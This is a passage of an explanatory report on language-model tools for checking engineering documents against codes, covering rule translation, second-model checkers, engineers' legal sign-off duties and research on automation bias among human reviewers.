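A firm can sometimes use rules that another organisation maintains. Wan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, connected a language model to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's software for checking buildings against energy codes. They asked for the lighting power allowance of a 500-square-metre bank. Models that answered directly or from retrieved text gave figures from 3,019 to 7,585 watts, partly because they used different tables in the standard. When the model passed the floor area, building type and edition of the standard to COMcheck, it consistently gave the correct answer of 3,019 watts. The model could still enter the wrong building type, and COMcheck can only apply the requirements its developers have encoded.

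Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to write outlines of checking programs. An outline lists the program's named parts and shows how they fit together, but leaves out the code inside them. They first trained the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning, which gave an outline a higher reward when it shared more named parts with one taken from a working program.

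The reinforcement stage reduced the average number of parts that did not belong from 21.6 to 18.6 per outline. The trained model's outlines also resembled the reference outlines more closely than those of five larger general models did, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. This does not show that the general models would write worse rules, because the measure penalises a different name for the same function, and the trained model had learned how the project names functions from 664 examples. An outline also contains no limits or unit conversions, so this test could not detect an error such as rounding 36 inches to 900 mm.

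*AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) puts more emphasis on when a system should withhold a verdict. In its framework, from Brunel University London and Shenyang University, a language model may find clauses and propose rules, but the comparison itself can use only approved rules. Before a rule is approved, someone must verify its source, check its units and symbols, and test it with values at the limits. If the evidence is incomplete or no approved rule applies, the system sends the item to a person and gives the reason.

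Most of the evidence for these systems comes from cases that the researchers chose or built.

| System | Material tested | Real project? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alnuzha and Bloch | Three building models | One of the three, used for the stored rules on the size of protected rooms | 30 of 30 requests matched to the right stored rule, 14 of 20 attempts to write new rules correct |
| Anand and colleagues | Ten hypothetical requirements, 270 labelled elements | No | 0.976 with the best model |
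| Wan and colleagues | A few demonstrations | No test on a complete project | No accuracy rate |
| Shi and colleagues | 68 pairs of rules and program outlines | The rules and programs came from one, but nobody ran the outlines on a building | Closer resemblance to the reference outlines |
| Chen and Cheng | Five small cases, with values typed in by hand or set for the test | Parts of anonymised drawings | No accuracy rate |

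None of these tests measured how many breaches a system would miss across a whole project. They are better evidence that approved rules run consistently than that a firm can translate a whole code into correct rules.

### Requirements that resist translation

Performance-based clauses set an outcome and leave the method to the designer. For example, a fire code might require that everyone can leave a hall before smoke makes the exits unusable. No property in the building model records this, so someone has to simulate the fire and the evacuation, and the result depends on assumptions about what burns and how quickly people react. A rule could confirm that the designer submitted a simulation, or compare its result with a limit, but an engineer would still have to judge the assumptions.

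A program cannot test judgment words such as "adequate clearance" until someone supplies a number. If the firm chooses 900 mm for the space around a pump, the software will apply that figure consistently, but the figure is the firm's interpretation and may be wrong for an unusually large pump. The firm should label such rules as its own policy so that nobody mistakes the number for part of the specification.

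Some clauses with clear numbers also need judgment because the wording does not specify how to measure. One of ARCHER's requirements sets a minimum clear height of 2 metres for doors, and the test building has an arched glass door. Its opening is about 1.84 metres high across the full width and 2.28 metres at the top of the arch, so the verdict depends on where the program measures. The correct label is a manual check. Anand and colleagues argue that no fixed set of measurements can cover every way of modelling a building, so some items will always need a person.

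Finally, the building model may lack the data a rule needs. Designers often leave out a room's intended use or a wall's fire rating because they don't need it to produce the drawings. Alnuzha and Bloch describe a system by Iversen and Huang that checked buildings against 130 clauses of Norwegian regulations without requiring extra data in the model. It handled only geometric requirements, and the designer still had to enter facts such as room use. Its results also did not distinguish missing data from a breach. Reporting missing data as a breach creates false alarms, though that is better than reporting it as a pass. A separate "query" verdict avoids both errors, but a sparse building model could produce so many queries that reviewers save little time.

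### A second model as the checker

For clauses that are hard to translate into executable rules, some firms may use a second language model to check the first one's verdict. This needs no rule library, and the second model can read any clause the first one can. But the second model may reject a correct verdict, or make the same mistake as the first and approve a wrong one.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model checkers reject correct work. The researchers gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as price, food and service. Each task had a correct version and one in which the restaurant failed exactly one criterion. The checker always saw the review that revealed the problem. The conditions differed only in how the assistant said it had checked its work and whether each review named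 its restaurant.

Across 4,551 judgments, the checkers caught more than 99 percent of the errors. Longer accounts made some checkers reject more correct recommendations, but did not lead the checkers to accept bad ones, which is the usual worry. In the worst case, a model rejected 58 percent of correct recommendations when it was given no account and 96 percent when it was given the most elaborate one. An engineer can learn very little from a rejection when the checker rejects nearly everything.

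The problem was mostly in the three open-weight models. Results for the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed as the accounts grew longer. Naming the restaurant on each review also reduced wrongful rejections, though it did not eliminate them. It helped because the stated reason for about 60 percent of the wrongful rejections without names was that the evidence could not be connected to the restaurant. An engineering tool can likewise label each passage with its document and clause, and each dimension with its door or pipe.

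Choosing restaurants is very different from reviewing drawings, and each error broke a single criterion with the evidence plainly visible. The detection rate would probably be lower if the checker had to find an exception that the search had missed. Wrongful rejections still matter in engineering because a tool might delete a correctly reported breach after the second model rejects it, leaving the non-compliance unreported. It is safer to keep the finding and show the engineer both opinions.

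### Whether two models make the same mistake

A second check is most useful when a mistake by the first model doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely. But Wan and colleagues found that, on the lighting question, GPT-4 and GPT-5 often took values from the same wrong part of the standard, an appendix for rating a building's overall performance. The researchers suggest that online examples favour that appendix. If so, models from other companies could make the same mistake, because they train on much of the same public text. This evidence covers one question and two models from one company, so it shows that models sometimes share errors, but not how often.

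Some errors do differ between models. Without the drawings, Samsami and Sayed's three models gave three different answers about the tie-off cable. A tool that compared the answers could have sent the question to a person.

Shared evidence is a more predictable cause of shared mistakes. If both models receive only the general specification, both will probably approve the galvanized pipe support, even if they come from different companies. Chen and Cheng warn that agreement does not count as independent confirmation when the checkers share models, prompts, retrieved text or earlier results. They also reject majority votes for settling safety-critical disagreements, since two models that both missed a clause could outvote the one that found it.

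A firm can make the second check more independent by having the second model repeat the review instead of reading the first model's explanation. The second model could run its own search, start from the drawing instead of the clause, and give its verdict before it receives the first model's. To find out whether this helps, the firm could plant errors in old submittals and count how many both models miss. If the first model misses 20 and the second catches only two of those, the extra check has added little, however well the second model performs on its own.

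## What sign-off requires of the engineer

Executable rules and second models both still depend on sign-off, because an engineer has to approve a rule before anyone uses it and a second model only gives the engineer another opinion to weigh. But a signature doesn't always commit the engineer to the same thing. US licensing law requires engineers to have controlled the work they seal, while US nuclear regulation requires someone other than the designer to verify a design. Both requirements are older than language models, and professional bodies have only recently begun to explain how the licensing requirement applies to AI.

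### Responsible charge and the seal

Each US state licenses its own engineers, who mark finished documents with a personal seal. Engineers may generally seal only work done under their "responsible charge". NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, publishes the *Model Law* (2023) as a template for state legislation. The *Model Law* defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. The definition in the Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility.

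The model law also treats some document review as engineering. Its definition of engineering practice includes reviewing construction products to monitor compliance with drawings and specifications, which is what a consultant does with a submittal. Consultants usually mark submittals with a review stamp instead of a seal, but under this definition someone still has to be in charge of the review. A permit office's approval is different because it gives permission to build but leaves the designer responsible for the design.

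The August 2023 edition of the model law describes the seal only as a symbol, image or list of information. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (17 June 2026) includes a proposal to add that the seal represents the engineer being "in responsible control of the sealed document".

States differ in how an engineer demonstrates control. *Responsible Charge*, in the Oregon Administrative Rules, lists acts such as choosing how to do the work, establishing quality controls, reviewing documents and correcting errors. An engineer must perform substantially everything on the list, so reading a finished report would not be enough.

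North Carolina has set out more specific expectations for AI. The state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), approved on 16 July, call on engineers to "maintain complete oversight of all data inputs". Engineers must also be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The guidelines interpret a binding rule on responsible charge. The state transportation department's training material, *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), puts the burden of demonstrating responsible charge on the engineer.

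Oversight of inputs could catch the galvanized pipe support, because an engineer who checks which documents the tool searched would notice if the project specification was missing. The requirement about reproducing the output is weaker than it sounds, because an engineer who is able to repeat the whole review by hand meets it without repeating any of it. The guidelines also tell engineers to validate AI outputs regularly and record how they did so, but they set no minimum amount of checking.

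Texas decided that its existing rules were adequate for AI. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), approved on 14 November, the state's licensing board describes AI as a tool and holds engineers "ultimately responsible for any work product they sign and seal". The board says engineers should review AI outputs for completeness as well as accuracy. In document review, completeness is harder to check because finding an omission requires an independent list, such as a door schedule.

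### Statements from professional bodies

In 2025, NCEES adopted a position statement saying that engineers must assess AI outputs critically, "performing independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability" before using them. The statement does not specify what makes a check independent, and it is not binding by itself. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to the state's engineers on 23 January 2026, with a covering letter explaining that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026).

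The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) takes a similar position in *Policy Statement 573*, adopted on 18 July 2024, which holds that "AI cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. The statement settles who is responsible but gives that person no guidance on how to check a tool's work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applies its code of ethics to a specific case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion that the newsletter PE Matters (2025) listed among newly available cases in September. In the case, an environmental engineer uses AI to draft a report and to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checks the report closely, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gives the plans only a "cursory review". The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions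 and lack safety features required by local regulations.

NSPE's ethics board did not object to AI drafting tools themselves, but it found that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge of them. It said AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work". The board accepted that the engineer's thorough review of the report had kept it under the engineer's direction and control, but criticised the engineer for sharing the client's private information with the software and for missing citations.

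The opinion also quotes NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which excludes reviewing documents after preparation "without involvement in the design and development process". Read literally, this would rule out any approval based only on a final check, however careful. But the engineer supplied the information for both the report and the plans, and checked both after the AI had produced them. The main difference was how thoroughly the engineer checked each one, so the board seems to have given more weight to thoroughness than to timing.

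For a compliance check, the safest reading of the sign-off requirement is that the engineer needs to choose the editions and contract documents, decide what the tool should look for, and then test its findings. An engineer who does this has a strong claim to be in charge of the review, but one who only signs the finished report does not.

The UK has no general equivalent of the US seal, and most engineers there can practise without a state licence, so professional institutions do more to set expectations. The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE) set up a working group of engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and representatives of AI start-ups. The group's first objective was a position statement, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*. On 9 November, Traviss (2026) reported the resulting statement in *CIBSE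 publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*. The statement covers AI's opportunities and risks for the sector, as well as safeguards. A position statement can influence what clients and courts expect of a competent engineer, but it does not create a legal approval like the seal.

### Independent verification in nuclear work

US nuclear regulation specifies whom a check must be independent of, which the NCEES statement leaves open. Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets quality assurance rules for the parts of a nuclear plant that prevent accidents or limit their consequences. Its third criterion requires designs to be verified by "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", though the verifiers may work for the same organisation as the designers. They can use methods such as a design review, an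 alternative or simplified calculation, or a test programme.

The engineer in responsible charge should be involved throughout the design, but the verifier must not have produced it, so one engineer cannot fill both roles for the same drawing.

Suppose one engineer designs a cooling-water pipe, an AI tool reviews the design, and a second engineer approves the tool's report. The second engineer did not design the pipe, so they are eligible to verify it. But the regulation requires a check of the design's adequacy, and this engineer has checked only a report about the design. Approval alone would therefore probably not count as verification. It could count if the second engineer also examined the drawings, questioned the assumptions and recalculated the critical values, whether or not they started from the tool's findings.

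This is an interpretation, because Appendix B does not mention AI. Someone could argue that running the tool is an alternative method of calculation, since engineers have long used software to verify designs. They would have to show that the tool is suitable, which is harder for a language model than for a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

If the designer runs the tool and approves the result, the requirement for a second person to check the design is not met. An engineer who directs an AI tool to produce a design is best treated as the designer, so somebody else has to verify the work.

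Wang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Workflow for Regulatory Reporting in Nuclear Construction*, propose using a language model to check construction records and write reports that include "approval suggestions" for inspectors. They have not yet tested the idea on a real project. In their example, a weld on a load-bearing beam has a 0.1-inch-deep undercut, a groove melted into the steel beside the weld. That depth exceeds both limits in the cited requirement, which allows 0.01 inches in a primary member if the weld runs across the direction of tension, and 1/32 of an inch (about 0.03) in all other cases.

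An undercut of 0.02 inches would be a better test of sign-off. It would fail under the first limit and pass under the second, so the verdict would depend on how the beam carries its load. An inspector who read only the model's suggestion would not know whether the model had applied the right limit, and would have to check the structural drawings or calculations to find out.

### Forms of sign-off in practice

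The design of the approval screen largely determines how much of this work a person has to do. Firms can combine the forms below.

| Form of sign-off | What the person has to look at | What they can approve unseen |
|---|---|---|
| One approval of the whole report | The signature box | Every verdict and all the evidence |
| Confirmation verdict by verdict | Each verdict on the list | The evidence, and anything missing from the list |
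| A written reason for each change | Enough evidence to justify the changes they make | The evidence for every verdict they accept |
| A second reviewer | Whatever the firm asks the second person to examine | Anything that both people skip |
| A random sample | The evidence for the selected verdicts | All the other verdicts |

A single approval is reasonable if the engineer has already reviewed the document independently and uses the tool's report to check for anything they missed. Without that earlier review, a single approval is hard to distinguish from the ceremonial review that *LAAF* warns about.

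An engineer who must confirm each verdict separately will at least reach the line about the pipe support. But that line might read "Pass: hot-dip galvanized steel, as specified" next to a matching clause from the general specification, and the engineer can confirm it with one click. A button that confirms all the remaining verdicts would turn this type of sign-off back into a single approval.

The tool can make sign-off more demanding by requiring the engineer to enter a piece of evidence before it shows its own verdict. For example, the engineer would read the clear width of the narrow exit door from the drawing and enter 810 mm. The tool had used 910 mm, so the mismatch would reveal its mistake. For the pipe support, the engineer could enter the clause that governs the material, though this would help only if they looked beyond the general specification. Entering evidence for every verdict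 would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, so a firm might require it only for items where a breach would be dangerous or expensive to correct.

Requiring a written reason when an engineer disagrees with the tool creates a useful record of the tool's mistakes, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. An engineer in a hurry can accept a doubtful pass with a click, whereas rejecting it means finding the right clause and writing an explanation. A firm could reduce this problem by requiring a reason upfront only when an engineer changes a fail to a pass, because that change removes a warning. Changing a pass to a query or a fail could take a single click, with the explanation added later.

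A second reviewer adds the most when they receive the deliverable and the requirements without the tool's verdicts or the first engineer's decisions. They must then find the evidence themselves, which is closer to nuclear verification. If they see an approved report instead, each reviewer may rely on the other to have checked the details. Independent review takes almost as much work as a second full review, so it makes the most sense for a few critical items.

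Surveyors in the UK already have rules for checking a sample of AI outputs, under a professional standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) that took effect on 9 March 2026. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* describes the rules for AI systems that produce a high volume of outputs. Firms must make randomised checks but need not check every output, and they remain accountable for each one.

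Sampling can reveal a problem with the tool, but it leaves most errors in place. Suppose a tool passes 500 items and 10 of those passes are wrong. An engineer who checks 50 at random, without making any mistakes, has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one error and will find one of the ten on average. Unless that discovery leads the firm to check the rest, the other nine remain, and the firm is just as accountable for them.

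### Does liability make reviewers careful?

The case for relying on sign-off rests mostly on incentives. An engineer who approves a bad review can lose their licence or face a claim for damages, while a language model faces neither penalty. The engineer knows the tool makes mistakes and can protect themselves by checking its work. They can also refuse to sign, which gives them some power over an employer who wants a faster answer. On this view, the law does not need to prescribe how to check, because the person at risk will find a method that suits the job.

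This argument has some force. Personal responsibility gives one identifiable person a reason to ask awkward questions, and North Carolina's burden of proof gives that person a reason to keep evidence of what they checked. If nobody were responsible, a firm under pressure could accept whatever the tool produced.

But liability does not give engineers more time to check each verdict, even when their licence is at stake. In the press release *CodeComply.Ai helps modernize building plan review with AI-powered automation* (19 March 2026), CivicPlus promises to cut plan review "from months to minutes". A note at the end leaves final compliance decisions to qualified reviewers. They can work that fast only if they check far less than before, yet their responsibility stays the same.

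Making engineers liable also doesn't give them information or skills they lack. An engineer who studies every finding will still miss a breach if the tool never examined the item and the report doesn't show that it was skipped. The engineer in NSPE's case had strong technical expertise, but had never used the drafting software before, and the mentor who used to review their work had just retired. The client found the errors first, even though the engineer was clearly responsible for the plans throughout.

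The same limit exists without AI. In 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator's drawings had replaced each long hanger rod with two shorter ones, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The structural engineering firm had reviewed and stamped those drawings, and two of its engineers later lost their Missouri licences. The threat of that penalty had not led anyone to check the connection properly. One collapse cannot show how often liability fails to prompt a proper check, because reviews in which a worried engineer caught the mistake go unreported.

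The threat is also weaker for some reviewers than for others. Many US states protect local governments from claims over negligent plan review. Private engineers' liability usually depends on whether they met the standards of their profession, not on whether the result was perfect. Colorado's engineering rules, republished by Justia, define a certification as a statement based on the engineer's "knowledge, information, and belief", not as a guarantee. If quick approval of AI reviews becomes normal practice, engineers who approve them quickly may find it easier to argue that they acted reasonably.

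Raybon, writing as executive director of Florida's engineering board, asks in *Artificial intelligence and the engineer* whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. That depends heavily on working conditions the engineer may not control. Liability is more likely to improve a review when the engineer can extend the deadline, open the underlying documents and bring in a specialist. In nuclear work, Appendix B addresses part of this problem by requiring that people with quality assurance duties have enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

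### Whether the EU's human oversight duty applies

The European Union's AI Act goes further than most professional rules in specifying what a human overseer needs. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limitations, interpret their output and override it. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output, or the absence of a warning, without adequate checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

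These duties will probably not apply to most tools for engineering document review, because they cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. One way to qualify is to fall under the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of infrastructure such as water supply and road traffic. An AI system that shuts down a pump when the pressure becomes dangerous might qualify, but a tool that checks the pump's data sheet before purchase plays no part in operating the network. The list also covers some decisions by public authorities, such as eligibility for essential benefits, but not building permits.

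The other route covers AI in products, such as lifts and machinery, that an outside body must assess under EU safety legislation. An AI controller inside a lift could qualify, but a program that reviews the lift's drawings is not part of the lift. A review tool that also controls equipment or monitors safety after construction would need a separate assessment.

A client can still put similar requirements in a contract. For the pumping station, the owner could require the consultant to name a reviewer competent in corrosion and materials, give that person access to every contract document, and allow a minimum number of hours for the most important submittals. The owner could also give the reviewer the right to halt an approval until they have resolved their queries.

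## Whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes

A reviewer with enough time and access to every contract document can catch the tool's mistakes, but many still get through. In experiments, professionals who receive wrong advice from an AI system often follow it, including some who would have found the right answer alone. A list of findings also draws reviewers' attention to the listed items and away from the rest of the document. Most of this evidence comes from medicine and software, so an engineering firm has to judge how far it applies.

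### Two ways to trust a tool too much

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines them this way for clinical work, and the definitions also apply to document review. An engineer makes an error of commission by confirming the pass for the narrow exit door, and an error of omission by overlooking a door that the tool never examined.

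Omissions are the bigger worry in document review because finding them takes more work. When the tool flags an item, the engineer knows where to look and usually which clause to read. Suppose a tool makes 500 checks and flags 12 items. An engineer who spends five minutes on each flag can check them all in an hour. Checking the other 488 results at the same pace would take about 41 hours, and finding a requirement the tool never considered would mean starting again from the standards.

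Bridge inspectors' work has already changed in this way. Crisan, who works for the software company Bentley, quotes one practitioner who said his team had gone from discovering defects on site to verifying those AI had already found. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* presents a similar change as a safety measure, since software that points out likely cracks can stop a tired inspector from missing one. The software rarely missed a continuous crack in the paper's test images. The same change is less promising for submittal review, where the best score in *AEC-Bench* was only 23 out of 100.

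### Professionals who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors in three of the six recommendations.

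Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The second group's scores include three cases with sound advice. If the flawed cases account for the whole gap, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

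The comparison group had correct AI advice, so this trial can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have with none. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. The AI was a predictive model that gave each cause a score, without a written argument. On the decisions where the model tended to be wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 percent of the time when working alone and 50 percent of the time when they saw the wrong predictions.

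Experience helps reviewers catch a model's mistakes, but less than a firm might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right or wrong | Fall |
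|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% and 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% and 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% and 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced radiologists still gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had simulated the AI and chosen how often it erred, so these percentages describe how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI and do not predict error rates in a real clinic.

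Confidence with technology may not help reviewers catch AI errors either. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a 2026 experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade, attributed to either an AI system or a fellow teacher. When the grade was too harsh, teachers were less likely to correct it if they thought an AI had given it. Younger teachers and those who called themselves confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge it.

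When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made little difference. An overly harsh grade is like a false alarm, and an overly lenient one is like a missed non-compliance, so this evidence suggests that the label alone would make engineers worse at rejecting false alarms but no worse at catching wrong passes. However, the teachers could see the wrong grade, whereas a reviewer may have no entry to question when the model misses a non-compliance.

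### Evidence of weaker effects

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks suited to their expertise. Engineers reviewing a real submittal know the subject and can lose their licences, so they should resemble the experts more than the crowd workers.

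*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found a modest effect among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold only 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38. The paper therefore puts automation bias at about 7 percent, or 38 of the 560 assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI was right, so the rate is lower than it would be if it covered only those where the AI was wrong.

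*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a hospital trial that found no sign that doctors were copying the AI. A classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. This is reassuring about daily practice, but the similarity doesn't show whether doctors noticed the chatbot's errors.

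Professionals can also ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well on the same cases. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) reports a study in which experienced auditors who lacked newly valued digital skills reacted defensively to AI-supported advice. If a firm only warns its reviewers against trusting the tool, they may reject more of its correct findings.

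### How a list of findings narrows the search

In most of these experiments, everyone knew which question to answer. Reviewing a drawing is more open-ended, because nobody knows how many defects there are or where they might be. Code review, in which programmers look for faults in each other's software, is more like drawing review.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines. The faults ranged from wrong logic to comments that didn't match the code. Each developer was asked to review up to three programs, each under a different condition:

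- In the manual condition, the developer started with only the code.
- In the automated condition, the developer also received a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran GPT-4.
- In the comprehensive condition, the developer received a review that correctly described every planted fault. The researchers had written it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and presented it as automatic.

Across 72 reviews, developers kept 89 percent of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Developers who started from a supplied review mostly kept to the parts of the code it mentioned, while the places manual reviewers commented on varied widely. Developers given ChatGPT's review found more minor issues than manual reviewers did, but they did not find a larger number of serious issues.

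Searching more narrowly did not measurably impair the developers' detection of serious faults in this experiment. But a firm that relies on a person to find what the tool missed needs that person to look beyond the tool's list, and these developers mostly didn't. The same habit could do more harm on a large set of drawings, where the list covers a smaller part of the document.

Developers didn't save time either, even with the complete list, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. The supplied review also didn't make them more confident in their own reviews. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) mentions an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) with a similar result. Developers acted on many of the automated comments, but the average pull request took longer to close.

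A small aviation experiment shows how a recommendation can stop people from looking for a decisive fact. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport in a simulated scenario where traffic made Hanover a poor option. Without AI, one pilot in eight chose Hanover without considering the traffic. When an AI system recommended Hanover, six in eight did. The groups were so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain, but a plausible pass for the galvanized pipe support could stop an engineer's search in the same way.

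### How far the findings apply to engineers

A brief literature search found no trial in which engineers or plan reviewers checked a language model's findings on drawings or submittals. The closest experiment it found was *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024), in which participants carried out a simulated drone inspection either without AI or with an AI aid that was right 80 percent of the time. Participants' vigilance and how they scanned the scene affected their performance, and Dalilian and Nembhard identified gaze patterns associated with missed information in each condition. Participants looked for visible damage and did not have to interpret a written requirement.

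Applying the medical results to engineering assumes that engineers treat a compliance verdict much as doctors treat a suggested diagnosis. Engineers may catch more of the model's mistakes, because they can often settle a question by reading a clause or a dimension, while a diagnosis may remain uncertain after every available test. They can also ask the contractor for more evidence and wait for the reply.

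Other differences make the engineer's job harder. A physician in a trial has a handful of cases and knows that each needs an answer, while an engineer may have to check hundreds of verdicts, most of them correct and uninteresting. Experiments usually last an hour or two, so they are weak evidence of how someone reviews after using a mostly reliable tool for a year. The medical figures therefore give a firm good reason to test its own reviewers, since they are a poor estimate of how many errors those reviewers will miss.

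### Why attention moves away from the tool's mistakes

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both kinds of error in a simulated flight task in 1999. Some participants had a monitoring aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, they were more likely to miss it than participants who watched the gauges without an aid. They also followed wrong instructions from the aid when accurate gauges contradicted them.

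Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such studies in 2010 and, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) explains, attributed both errors to how people divide their attention. Busy people give less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling. This habit is sensible when the machine is usually right, which helps explain why telling people to be careful doesn't stop it. Later work with language models has also looked at fluent written reasoning, and the studies of experts have shown that how strong the effect is depends heavily on the person and the task.

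#### Effort and time pressure

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction required extra effort. That finding counts against approval screens that let reviewers pass a document with one click but require a written reason to reject it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts abandoned correct judgments at about the same rate with or without time pressure, around 7 percent, but their estimates ended up further from the truth under pressure. The study had too few usable results for a firm statistical test. It also asked the experts for one estimate at a time, so it could not show what happens when a deadline makes a reviewer skip items.

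#### Rare errors

A better tool gives reviewers fewer mistakes to find, and people often miss rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that much of this effect disappeared if people could correct a hasty response, though Wolfe and colleagues still found it in simulated luggage screening.

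A better tool can still leave fewer errors overall, even if reviewers become less alert when using it. Suppose one tool wrongly passes 50 items in every 1,000 and the reviewer catches 60 percent of them, leaving 20. A better tool wrongly passes 10, and the less alert reviewer catches 30 percent, leaving 7. The building is safer with the better tool, but the reviewer now removes only 3 errors instead of 30. A firm that still assumes its reviewers catch 60 percent would expect 4 errors to remain instead of 7.

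#### Many false alarms

Reviewers can also start to ignore the flags. If only four of a tool's 40 flags are real breaches, an engineer who dismissed them all unread would be right nine times out of ten. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, notes that human-factors researchers call the neglect of a useful system "disuse" and that false alarms often cause it.

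This complicates the usual advice to set a tool to flag anything doubtful. Extra flags may raise the tool's recall, but the gain is lost if the engineer stops reading carefully by the thirtieth flag. A firm can check for this by comparing how reviewers treat real breaches at the top and bottom of a long list.

#### Fluent explanations

A written explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Showing sources worked better because it encouraged people to accept the correct suggestions and reject the incorrect ones. Other experiments, summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, suggest one reason is that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone.

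For the narrow exit door, a picture of the dimension lines therefore seems more useful than a paragraph on why the door complies. But *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested tutors and online workers on decisions about teaching, found that highlighting the relevant passage had no notable effect on over-reliance. When the AI gave them only a wrong label, tutors chose wrongly 66 percent of the time and online workers 75.5 percent.

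#### Loss of skill

An engineer who only confirms findings gets less practice at finding things. The best evidence that this matters comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres began using AI in other colonoscopies. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

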